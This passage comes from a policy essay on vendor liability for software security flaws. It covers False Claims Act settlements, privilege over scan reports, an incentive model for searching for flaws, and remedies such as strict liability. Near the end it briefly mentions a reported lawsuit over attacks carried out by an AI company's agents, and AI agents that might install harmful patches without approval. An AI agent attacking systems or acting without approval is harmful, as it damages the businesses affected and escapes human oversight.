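A vendor that breaks a security promise to a federal agency may face a claim under the False Claims Act as well as a contract claim. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each violation. An employee or other insider can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

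A vendor can face a legal claim for skipping a test it promised to do. Guidehouse, a consulting company, helped run a website where New Yorkers applied for federally funded rent assistance. The site opened in June 2021 and closed about 12 hours later because applicants' personal information had become accessible online. In 2024 Guidehouse paid $7.6 million to settle the case and acknowledged that it had not completed the security testing its contract required. If a future contract requires an AI scan, a vendor that skips the scan and still bills the government will take the same risk.

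The case against Illumina concerned flaws in the product itself. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and its software controls who can see and change patients' test results. Erica Lenore joined the company in May 2020 and later became a director responsible for products already on the market. In September 2023 she sued Illumina on the government's behalf in Rhode Island.

According to the complaint in *United States of America ex rel. Erica A. Lenore v. Illumina, Inc* (2023), customers had complained by 2019 that the software was locking them out. Illumina responded by disabling a safeguard, which let ordinary users delete patient data, turn off firewalls and alter test results. It also wrote usernames and passwords directly into its software. In July 2020 a team led by Lenore found that Illumina had never run a penetration test on any product. Nobody was checking the inbox for security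 reports, which contained a warning from the Department of Homeland Security.

The drug company Roche tested the software in October 2021 and reported vulnerabilities to Illumina. Illumina told the government about them through a recall in August 2022. It gave one flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The complaint alleges that Illumina knew of the same weakness in other products but did not recall them, and that it launched a new machine with a known high-severity flaw.

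That August an attendee at a hacking conference showed Illumina's staff how to break into one of its machines in 15 minutes. Lenore tried to arrange meetings about newly identified flaws, but two executives cancelled them, saying they wanted to keep the matter within research and development. She reported this to the compliance department. On 1 September one of the executives fired her by video call, citing restructuring.

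Illumina settled in July 2025 for $9.8 million, including $4.3 million in restitution, and Lenore received $1.9 million. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that Illumina had lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and had falsely claimed to follow international and NIST standards. It contended that Illumina's claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Illumina denied the allegations, and the department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* confirms that there was no finding of liability.

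In a similar future case, the government could cite cheap AI scanners to argue that a vendor's programme for finding flaws was inadequate. It would still have to prove that the vendor knowingly made a false claim, so declining to buy a scanner would not be enough. A vendor would be at greater risk if it certified that its testing met current standards without checking whether those standards had changed.

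IAPP's *When cybersecurity becomes a compliance obligation* predicts that Illumina's settlement will help private plaintiffs bring negligence claims and that federal practice may become the baseline in commercial contracts. The second prediction is more convincing. A settlement sets no precedent, and private plaintiffs would still have to establish a duty of care and overcome the economic loss rule. But a vendor that improves its testing to satisfy a federal agency can easily promise the same testing to other customers.

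Enforcement has continued in 2026. In June the defence contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 over missing security controls on two Navy contracts, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In November two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, settled for $13 million over security requirements in Army, missile defence and NASA contracts, according to the law firm Sidley. Those cases depended on requirements in the contracts, so a contractor could face a similar claim for not running an AI scan only if its contract required one, expressly or through a phrase such as "industry standards".

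Insurance may cover part of the penalty. Sidley reports that in September 2026 a federal court in Virginia ordered an insurer to cover the part of Guidehouse's $7.6 million settlement above the first $5 million. The policy excluded "dishonest" and "fraudulent" acts, but the court held that the exclusion did not apply. Insurers may respond by tightening such exclusions or by asking contractors to prove they ran the tests they promised.

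### Weak buyers and outsiders

A small customer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. If the clinic pays $24,000 a year under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees, and a breach costs it $600,000, it can recover at most 4% of its loss. It probably also has no right to see scan results or demand faster patches. A large bank can negotiate all of these terms, and DORA requires EU banks to obtain audit rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

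The clinic may still benefit from what larger customers negotiate. If a hospital chain makes the vendor scan its appointment system and fix the serious flaws, the clinic will receive the same corrected code. It will benefit less if the chain negotiates faster service, because the vendor can serve the chain first.

The clinic's patients cannot normally enforce the contract, because they are not parties to it and commercial contracts often state that outsiders gain no rights. A False Claims Act settlement does not compensate them either, since the money goes to the government and the whistleblower. The payments can also be small for a large vendor. Illumina's $9.8 million settlement was about 0.2% of the annual revenue stated in Lenore's complaint. The threat of losing the right to sell to federal agencies would give a company of that size a much stronger reason to find and fix flaws in its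 software.

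## Whether liability encourages companies to look for flaws

The threat of losing government sales may push a vendor to search its software for flaws, but a search also creates a dated record of what the vendor knew. If attackers later exploit a flaw listed in that record, the vendor may be in a worse legal position than if it had never searched.

Such records can be very detailed. In August 2026 Techdirt republished a ProPublica investigation of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about Project Glasswing. According to one slide, Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. In a recording of the meeting that ProPublica saw, a manager said that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up with the patching. If attackers had used one of those bugs in June, a plaintiff's lawyer would have wanted the slide, the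 recording and the full list of bugs.

### What a scan record proves

Suppose thieves copy a clinic's patient records through a flaw that the clinic's software vendor never knew about. If the patients sue the vendor, they have to prove that a careful vendor would have searched the code and that the search would have found the flaw. If the vendor's scanner had confirmed the flaw eight weeks before the theft, the patients would not have to prove either point and could argue that the vendor should have fixed it in that time.

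During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. For a software vendor, these include scan reports, bug tracker entries and engineers' messages about them. A vendor that expects a lawsuit must preserve these records. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the vendor. Routine deletion before any dispute is generally lawful, but a vendor that deletes its list of unfixed flaws loses the record it needs to fix them.

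Federal evidence rules give more protection to repairs made after a breach than to searches for flaws made before it. A plaintiff cannot use a later patch to prove that the vendor was negligent, because allowing this might discourage repairs. No similar rule excludes a scan report written before the breach.

A good record can also help the vendor. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler tells clients that companies are expected to document when they learned of a flaw, what they did and why. A vendor that can show it fixed the most dangerous flaws first, and had a sensible reason for postponing the one in dispute, has a much better defence than one relying on its engineers' memories. The delay may be justified. FTI Consulting's *Unintended Consequences* points out that old infrastructure, or the need to keep a business running, can make AI findings hard to fix quickly.

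### The Capital One report

A company might hope to keep scan reports confidential by having its lawyers order them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work product doctrine protects documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. Capital One relied on the work product doctrine after an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

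Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) reports that the bank confirmed the breach in July 2019 and hired outside lawyers the next day. Four days later the lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm that already had a contract with the bank for the same kind of work. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, but the bank then shared it with its board, regulators, auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

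The bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without it. It showed the first but not the second. The work matched the earlier contract, and the bank had initially paid for it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. In June 2020 a district judge upheld the order to hand over the report. The judge considered only work product, according to National Law Review, so the ruling did not settle how attorney-client privilege applies to such reports.

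A routine AI scan before a software release would probably fail both parts of the test, because nobody has yet threatened to sue and the vendor would want the results anyway. Sending the report to a lawyer first would not change its purpose. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* places the ruling among several in which courts scrutinized claims that security firms' work was protected, including cases against Dominion Dental and Premera Blue Cross.

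Even a successful claim of privilege would protect only the document or communication. The patients' lawyer could still ask an engineer under oath whether the vendor knew about the flaw in March. The patients' expert could also scan the old code and find the flaw again, but that would not prove when the vendor learned of it.

Capital One warned the court that the order would encourage companies to hire unfamiliar investigators after a breach, or to stop keeping a security firm on retainer. The judge replied in a footnote that companies could use different vendors, teams or scopes of work. Faegre Drinker argued that the magistrate judge's original order discouraged companies from using forensic firms for prevention and planning. The worry is more serious for preventive scans than for reports like Mandiant's, because a bank that has just lost 100 million people's data has to investigate, while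 a vendor that has not been attacked can decline to scan.

### Choosing not to know

Deliberate ignorance does not always protect a company. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could treat the company as knowing about the rival's patent. This doctrine, called wilful blindness, applies only if the defendant believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough.

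A vendor that has never bought an AI scanner has probably not been wilfully blind. A vendor would be at much greater risk of being found so if a trial scan of one component confirmed 30 serious flaws and a manager cancelled the remaining scans to avoid learning about more, in an email that would become part of the evidence.

Patients suing for negligence do not need to prove wilful blindness, because constructive knowledge also covers flaws the vendor carelessly failed to discover. Not looking for flaws therefore protects a vendor most under rules that require actual knowledge, and less under negligence if the court accepts that a careful vendor would have looked.

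### A simple model

The following model shows when a search would reduce a company's expected liability. Let q be the chance that its product contains a serious flaw that a search would find, h the chance that someone exploits the flaw if it remains, and L the resulting loss. The company pays a share λ₀ of the loss if it did not know about the flaw and λ₁ if it did. Both are averages that allow for claims that fail. If the company does not search, its expected liability is

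**qhλ₀L**

If it searches and fixes a share f of the flaws, its expected liability is

**qh(1 − f)λ₁L**

The search lowers liability if (1 − f)λ₁ is less than λ₀, or in other words if

**f > 1 − λ₀/λ₁**

In the worked example about negligence, fixing everything that a scan found would prevent $800,000 of expected harm a year. Using that figure for qhL gives these results:

| λ₀ | λ₁ | Share fixed (f) | Liability without search | Liability with search |
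|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $160,000 | $96,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $400,000 | $240,000 |

When λ₀ is 0.2, a company has to fix more than two thirds of the flaws before searching lowers its liability. When λ₀ is 0.5, it has to fix more than one sixth. Courts raise λ₀ when they apply constructive knowledge, because companies then pay more often for flaws they should have found. The incentive to search therefore depends on how readily courts apply constructive knowledge and on what share of the flaws the company can fix.

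A company that fixed only 12% of the flaws it found would almost always increase its liability by searching for them. That was the share of Anthropic's open-source reports known to have been fixed by November. Tal Kollender, a former hacker who founded the security company Remedio, told Fortune (2026) that a tool like Mythos is an "incredibly expensive alarm" if companies cannot keep up with the repairs. Kollender sells a platform for security repairs, but the liability arithmetic supports this claim.

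**Adding the costs.** If a search costs S and fixing every flaw would cost R, the company saves money overall only if

**S + fR < qhL[λ₀ − (1 − f)λ₁]**

In the worked example, searching (S) and repairs (R) cost $300,000 each, and liability alone would not persuade the vendor to search in any of the three cases. In the second case, the vendor would spend $540,000 to cut its liability by $64,000. Searching and fixing everything would prevent $800,000 of harm for $600,000, but liability alone would persuade the vendor to do it only if λ₀ were above 75%. A free scanner would lower that threshold only to 37.5%, because the vendor would still have to pay for repairs.

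Once the vendor has searched, fixing everything it found would cost $300,000 and remove $480,000 of expected liability. Heavy liability for known flaws thus encourages a company to fix the flaws it has found but discourages it from searching for them.

The model makes searching for flaws look less attractive than it is. It leaves out the company's own losses from a breach, such as lost customers and the cost of cleaning up. It treats every flaw as equally dangerous, although a company that starts with the worst can remove most of the risk with fewer repairs. It uses the same λ₁ for a flaw discovered last week as for one left open for two years, when λ₁ should be lower for the recent one. It also ignores the fact that a careful search can help the company defend itself over flaws that the search missed.

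Some other omissions make the model understate a company's reluctance to search. A thief who steals the list of unfixed flaws can exploit them more easily, which raises h, and a faulty patch can cause losses of its own. On balance, the model probably still exaggerates how reluctant a well-run company would be. It is more realistic for a company with few engineers, little reputation to lose and a lot of old code.

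### Rescorla's doubt about finding flaws

Liability rules that encourage companies to search for flaws are useful only if searching makes people safer. Rescorla questioned whether it does in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Disclosing a flaw, even with a patch, shows criminals how to attack everyone who has not installed the patch. If nobody else would have found the flaw, it would have been safer not to disclose it.

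Rescorla calculated that disclosure lowers the expected cost of intrusions only if

**p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂**

where p is the chance that criminals would otherwise find the same flaw, C₁ is the cost of their attacks while it is secret, and C₂ is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, disclosure is worthwhile only if p is above 80%.

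To estimate p, Rescorla used a US government database of vulnerabilities to examine whether discoveries in a given release became rarer as it aged. A clear decline would have suggested that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. In the most favourable analysis, the number of flaws halved about every two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. He concluded that the evidence for the value of looking for flaws was weak and suggested moving some of that effort to recovery and faster patching.

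Rescorla acknowledged that the data were poor, and he could not measure how hard people were searching. He also assumed that researchers find flaws in random order, so two people would seldom find the same one. That assumption is less plausible when defenders and criminals run similar AI models on the same code. He made an exception for research into automatic discovery, and noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix flaws without disclosing them.

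Rescorla's objection is weak when a vendor scans its product before release, because the vendor can fix flaws before any customer runs the software. The objection is more serious for old products, because criminals can study a patch to learn what it fixed, and AI helps them do so before operators such as the clinic have installed it. Encouraging vendors to search old code will therefore do more good if operators can also patch faster, preferably automatically.

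### Why Sistany wants an independent record

If the law requires companies to act on flaws they know about, they can comply most cheaply by looking less hard for them. Sistany calls such a duty a "tax on looking" and credits the warning to Rescorla, although Rescorla's argument was mainly about the harm from disclosure. If a vendor reports few flaws, a regulator cannot tell whether the code is good or the vendor barely looked.

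Sistany proposes sending a record of findings to a third party before the vendor can edit it. CISA already has such a record for federal agencies, in the dashboard that receives their scan results. For vendors, he suggests that the record could come through an auditor's access, a continuing duty under a certification scheme, a statement held in escrow or a term in a purchasing contract. He does not say which would work best.

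A record of findings would not be enough if the vendor decided how thoroughly to search. The vendor could run a weak model once over its safest files and truthfully report that it had found nothing. The third party would also need to know the scan's scope and settings, or have the right to run its own scan. Cheap AI makes an independent scan more practical, because an auditor could scan a random sample of the code and compare the results with the vendor's.

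If the argument is right, companies should start finding fewer flaws once a law bases their duties on what they know, without an independent record of it. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities, which applies from December 2027, will come close to a test. Comparing the number of flaws found before and after that date would be misleading, because better tools will raise it. Researchers could instead compare installed software, which the Act covers, with hosted software, which it mostly does not. They would need vendors to share their counts, which few have a reason to do.

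### Evidence from environmental self-audits

American states faced a similar problem with pollution. A factory that audits its own compliance may discover violations, and prosecutors can use the audit report to find them. Many states therefore passed laws to encourage self-auditing. Some made audit reports privileged, so that the government could not use them as evidence. Some gave immunity from penalties to companies that reported their own violations. Others only reduced the penalties, following a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1995. To qualify under the EPA policy, a company had to disclose a violation within 10 days of discovering it (extended to 21 days in 2000) and correct it within 60 days.

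Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied toxic emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states between 1989 and 2003. They compared emissions under the different laws, accounting for permanent differences between industries in each state and for changes over time. A second version also accounted for the previous year's emissions.

| Protection | Effect on emissions, first version | Effect on emissions, second version |
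|---|---|---|
| Privilege for audit reports | 15.7% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Complete immunity for reported violations | 11.7% higher | 4.5% higher |
| Reduced penalties for small businesses only | 8.7% lower | 11% lower |

Guerrero and Innes concluded that privilege encouraged companies to audit themselves, while complete immunity weakened their reasons to avoid polluting. The abstract of the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), repeats both findings but does not mention reduced penalties.

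The two effects are hard to separate because 20 of the 22 states with immunity also had privilege, and only four states had privilege without immunity. By the study's estimates, a state that adopted both would have had emissions only about 4% lower. The study also did not count audits, so it could not show directly that more auditing caused the improvement.

A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures casts doubt on that explanation. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, reported that the survey found no effect of privilege and immunity laws on self-auditing or disclosure. Both worked for the EPA, which opposed the laws. Managers may also misremember or misreport why they audit, so the survey does not refute the emissions study. But it leaves unclear how privilege could have reduced pollution.

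The evidence modestly supports protecting software companies that search for flaws, and weighs more strongly against excusing them from the consequences of what they find. The comparison with environmental audits is imperfect because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions without seeing the audit report. Patients whose records were stolen may be unable to prove what the vendor knew without its scan reports, so making those reports privileged would do more harm than privilege for environmental audits.

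### Comparing four remedies

Lawmakers could respond by requiring companies to search for flaws, protecting companies that search and fix flaws on schedule, requiring disclosure of remediation coverage, or imposing strict liability. The table applies invented changes to the model's first case, where λ₀ = 0.2 and λ₁ = 0.6.

| Remedy | Change in the model | Share of flaws a company must fix before searching lowers its liability |
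|---|---|---|
| None | None | More than 67% |
| Duty to search | λ₀ rises to 0.5 | More than 17% |
| Protection for fixing on schedule | λ₁ falls to 0.3 | More than 33% |
| Disclosure of remediation coverage | No direct change | More than 67% |
| Strict liability | λ₀ rises to 0.6 | Any share |

A legal duty to search for flaws would remove most of the advantage a company gains from not knowing about them. American courts could develop this duty through ordinary negligence law, without waiting for a legislature, and could make it stricter for more dangerous products. But a company could satisfy a vague duty with a token scan, and precise requirements would soon be out of date. The duty also wouldn't provide more engineers to make repairs. A company that can fix only a tenth of the flaws it finds would still increase its liability by searching thoroughly, so it would have a strong incentive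 to search badly.

**Protection for companies that search and fix on schedule** deals with that problem by rewarding repairs as well as searches. A company would know in advance what it had to do and could record its findings candidly. The main objection is that someone harmed by a known flaw might get less compensation because the deadline for fixing it had not passed. Companies could also do no more than the schedule requires, leaving easy repairs until the last permitted day. The results for complete immunity suggest that a generous version could make software less safe.

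A legislature could limit the harm by protecting companies only from fines and from the exemplary damages that Texas's law covers. It should also make the protection depend on repairing dangerous flaws quickly, which the existing safe harbours in Ohio and Texas do not clearly require.

If vendors disclosed their **remediation coverage**, the share of confirmed flaws they fix, customers could compare products before anyone is harmed. A hospital choosing between two appointment systems could pick the vendor that fixes 95% of its confirmed flaws over one that fixes 60%, which would give vendors a commercial reason to hire more engineers. No court would have to decide who was careless. However, a vendor can raise its percentage by dismissing real findings as false alarms, or by searching less if it does not have to publish its scan settings. A clinic with no security staff could make little use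 of those settings, and criminals could use low published percentages to choose which products to examine.

**Strict liability** comes closest to making the vendor's knowledge irrelevant. If the vendor pays the same share for known and unknown flaws, every repair lowers its liability, and it can choose between scanning, redesigning the product and dropping a risky feature. Courts would not have to decide how many runs of which model were reasonable. But the vendor would also pay for flaws that no affordable search could have found, and might pass the cost to customers or leave the market. Operators that expect the vendor to pay might be less careful about installing patches. A scan record would still make a defect easier to prove, so in practice λ₁ would remain slightly above λ₀.

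Strict liability is the best choice for software that can physically injure people, because the harm is severe and the victims cannot judge the code. For purely financial losses, which one mistake can cause at thousands of businesses, it would be safer to require companies to search for flaws and give them limited protection from liability if they repair those flaws promptly. Disclosure would also be useful for large customers, but it is too easy to manipulate to work alone.

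### Patches that break systems

Any rule that rewards fast repairs will also produce more patches, some of them faulty. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious outage, and the risks are independent, a vendor that issues 200 patches has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A protection scheme should therefore count a repair only if the vendor tested it, and allow more time when a rushed change could stop a hospital or power station from working.

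Security Boulevard warns that regulators may call it unreasonable to use AI security tools recklessly, without enough human oversight. A company could reduce that risk by putting a person in charge of the tool's changes, testing each patch, installing it on a few machines first, and keeping a way to reverse it. The commentary also warns that attackers might corrupt an automated patching system, and that one bad patch could hit thousands of companies at once. It gives no failure rates, so the size of these risks is unknown.

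The supplier of the AI tool could also be liable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its AI agents and that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Because the lawsuit concerns attacks, it is weak evidence of whether a supplier would be liable for a scanner that misses a flaw.

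A company that supplies an AI scanner has a good defence when the scanner misses a flaw, since no tool finds every flaw and the software vendor using it could have run other tests. The supplier's position is weaker if its agent installs a harmful patch without anyone's approval. Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch, which makes it easier for Anthropic to argue that the customer was responsible. But an engineer who approves 80 patches in an afternoon has not meaningfully reviewed them, and a court might give that approval little weight.

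### Small firms, volunteers and paperwork

Liability for known flaws is hardest on those least able to fix them. If a scan confirms 30 flaws in a small vendor's product and its only engineer can repair two a month, the vendor will have fixed 12 of them, or 40%, after six months. With the model's first set of figures, the scan would have raised the vendor's liability. Many operators are in a similar position. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* cites dentists' offices, hospitals and municipal systems as likely to have older technology and fewer resources to secure it. Longer deadlines for moderate flaws would help small vendors and these operators, but a flaw that exposes a million patients is just as dangerous when a small company wrote the code.

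Volunteers can avoid learning about flaws even more easily than companies can, by no longer reading reports or by abandoning the project. Making them liable for flaws that others report to them would probably leave more free software without a maintainer. The vendors that profit from a volunteer's component are in a better position to search it for flaws and pay for the repairs.

Larger companies may respond to liability with paperwork. Sistany distinguishes between reducing the number of unfixed flaws, controlling who may decide to leave them unfixed, and documenting those decisions for outsiders. Because a court or regulator can see only the documents, companies may spend money on improving them instead of the software. A vendor could have a committee, a form and a well-written reason for every postponed repair and still ship the same flaws every year.

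Sistany proposes that companies either have a named person accept each release's unfixed flaws in writing, with a date for reconsidering them, or block releases whose coverage falls below a set level. The second option is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but a company that sets its own level can lower it when a release is late. An outside auditor could make both options more useful by checking a sample of the postponed flaws a year later to see how many the company had fixed.
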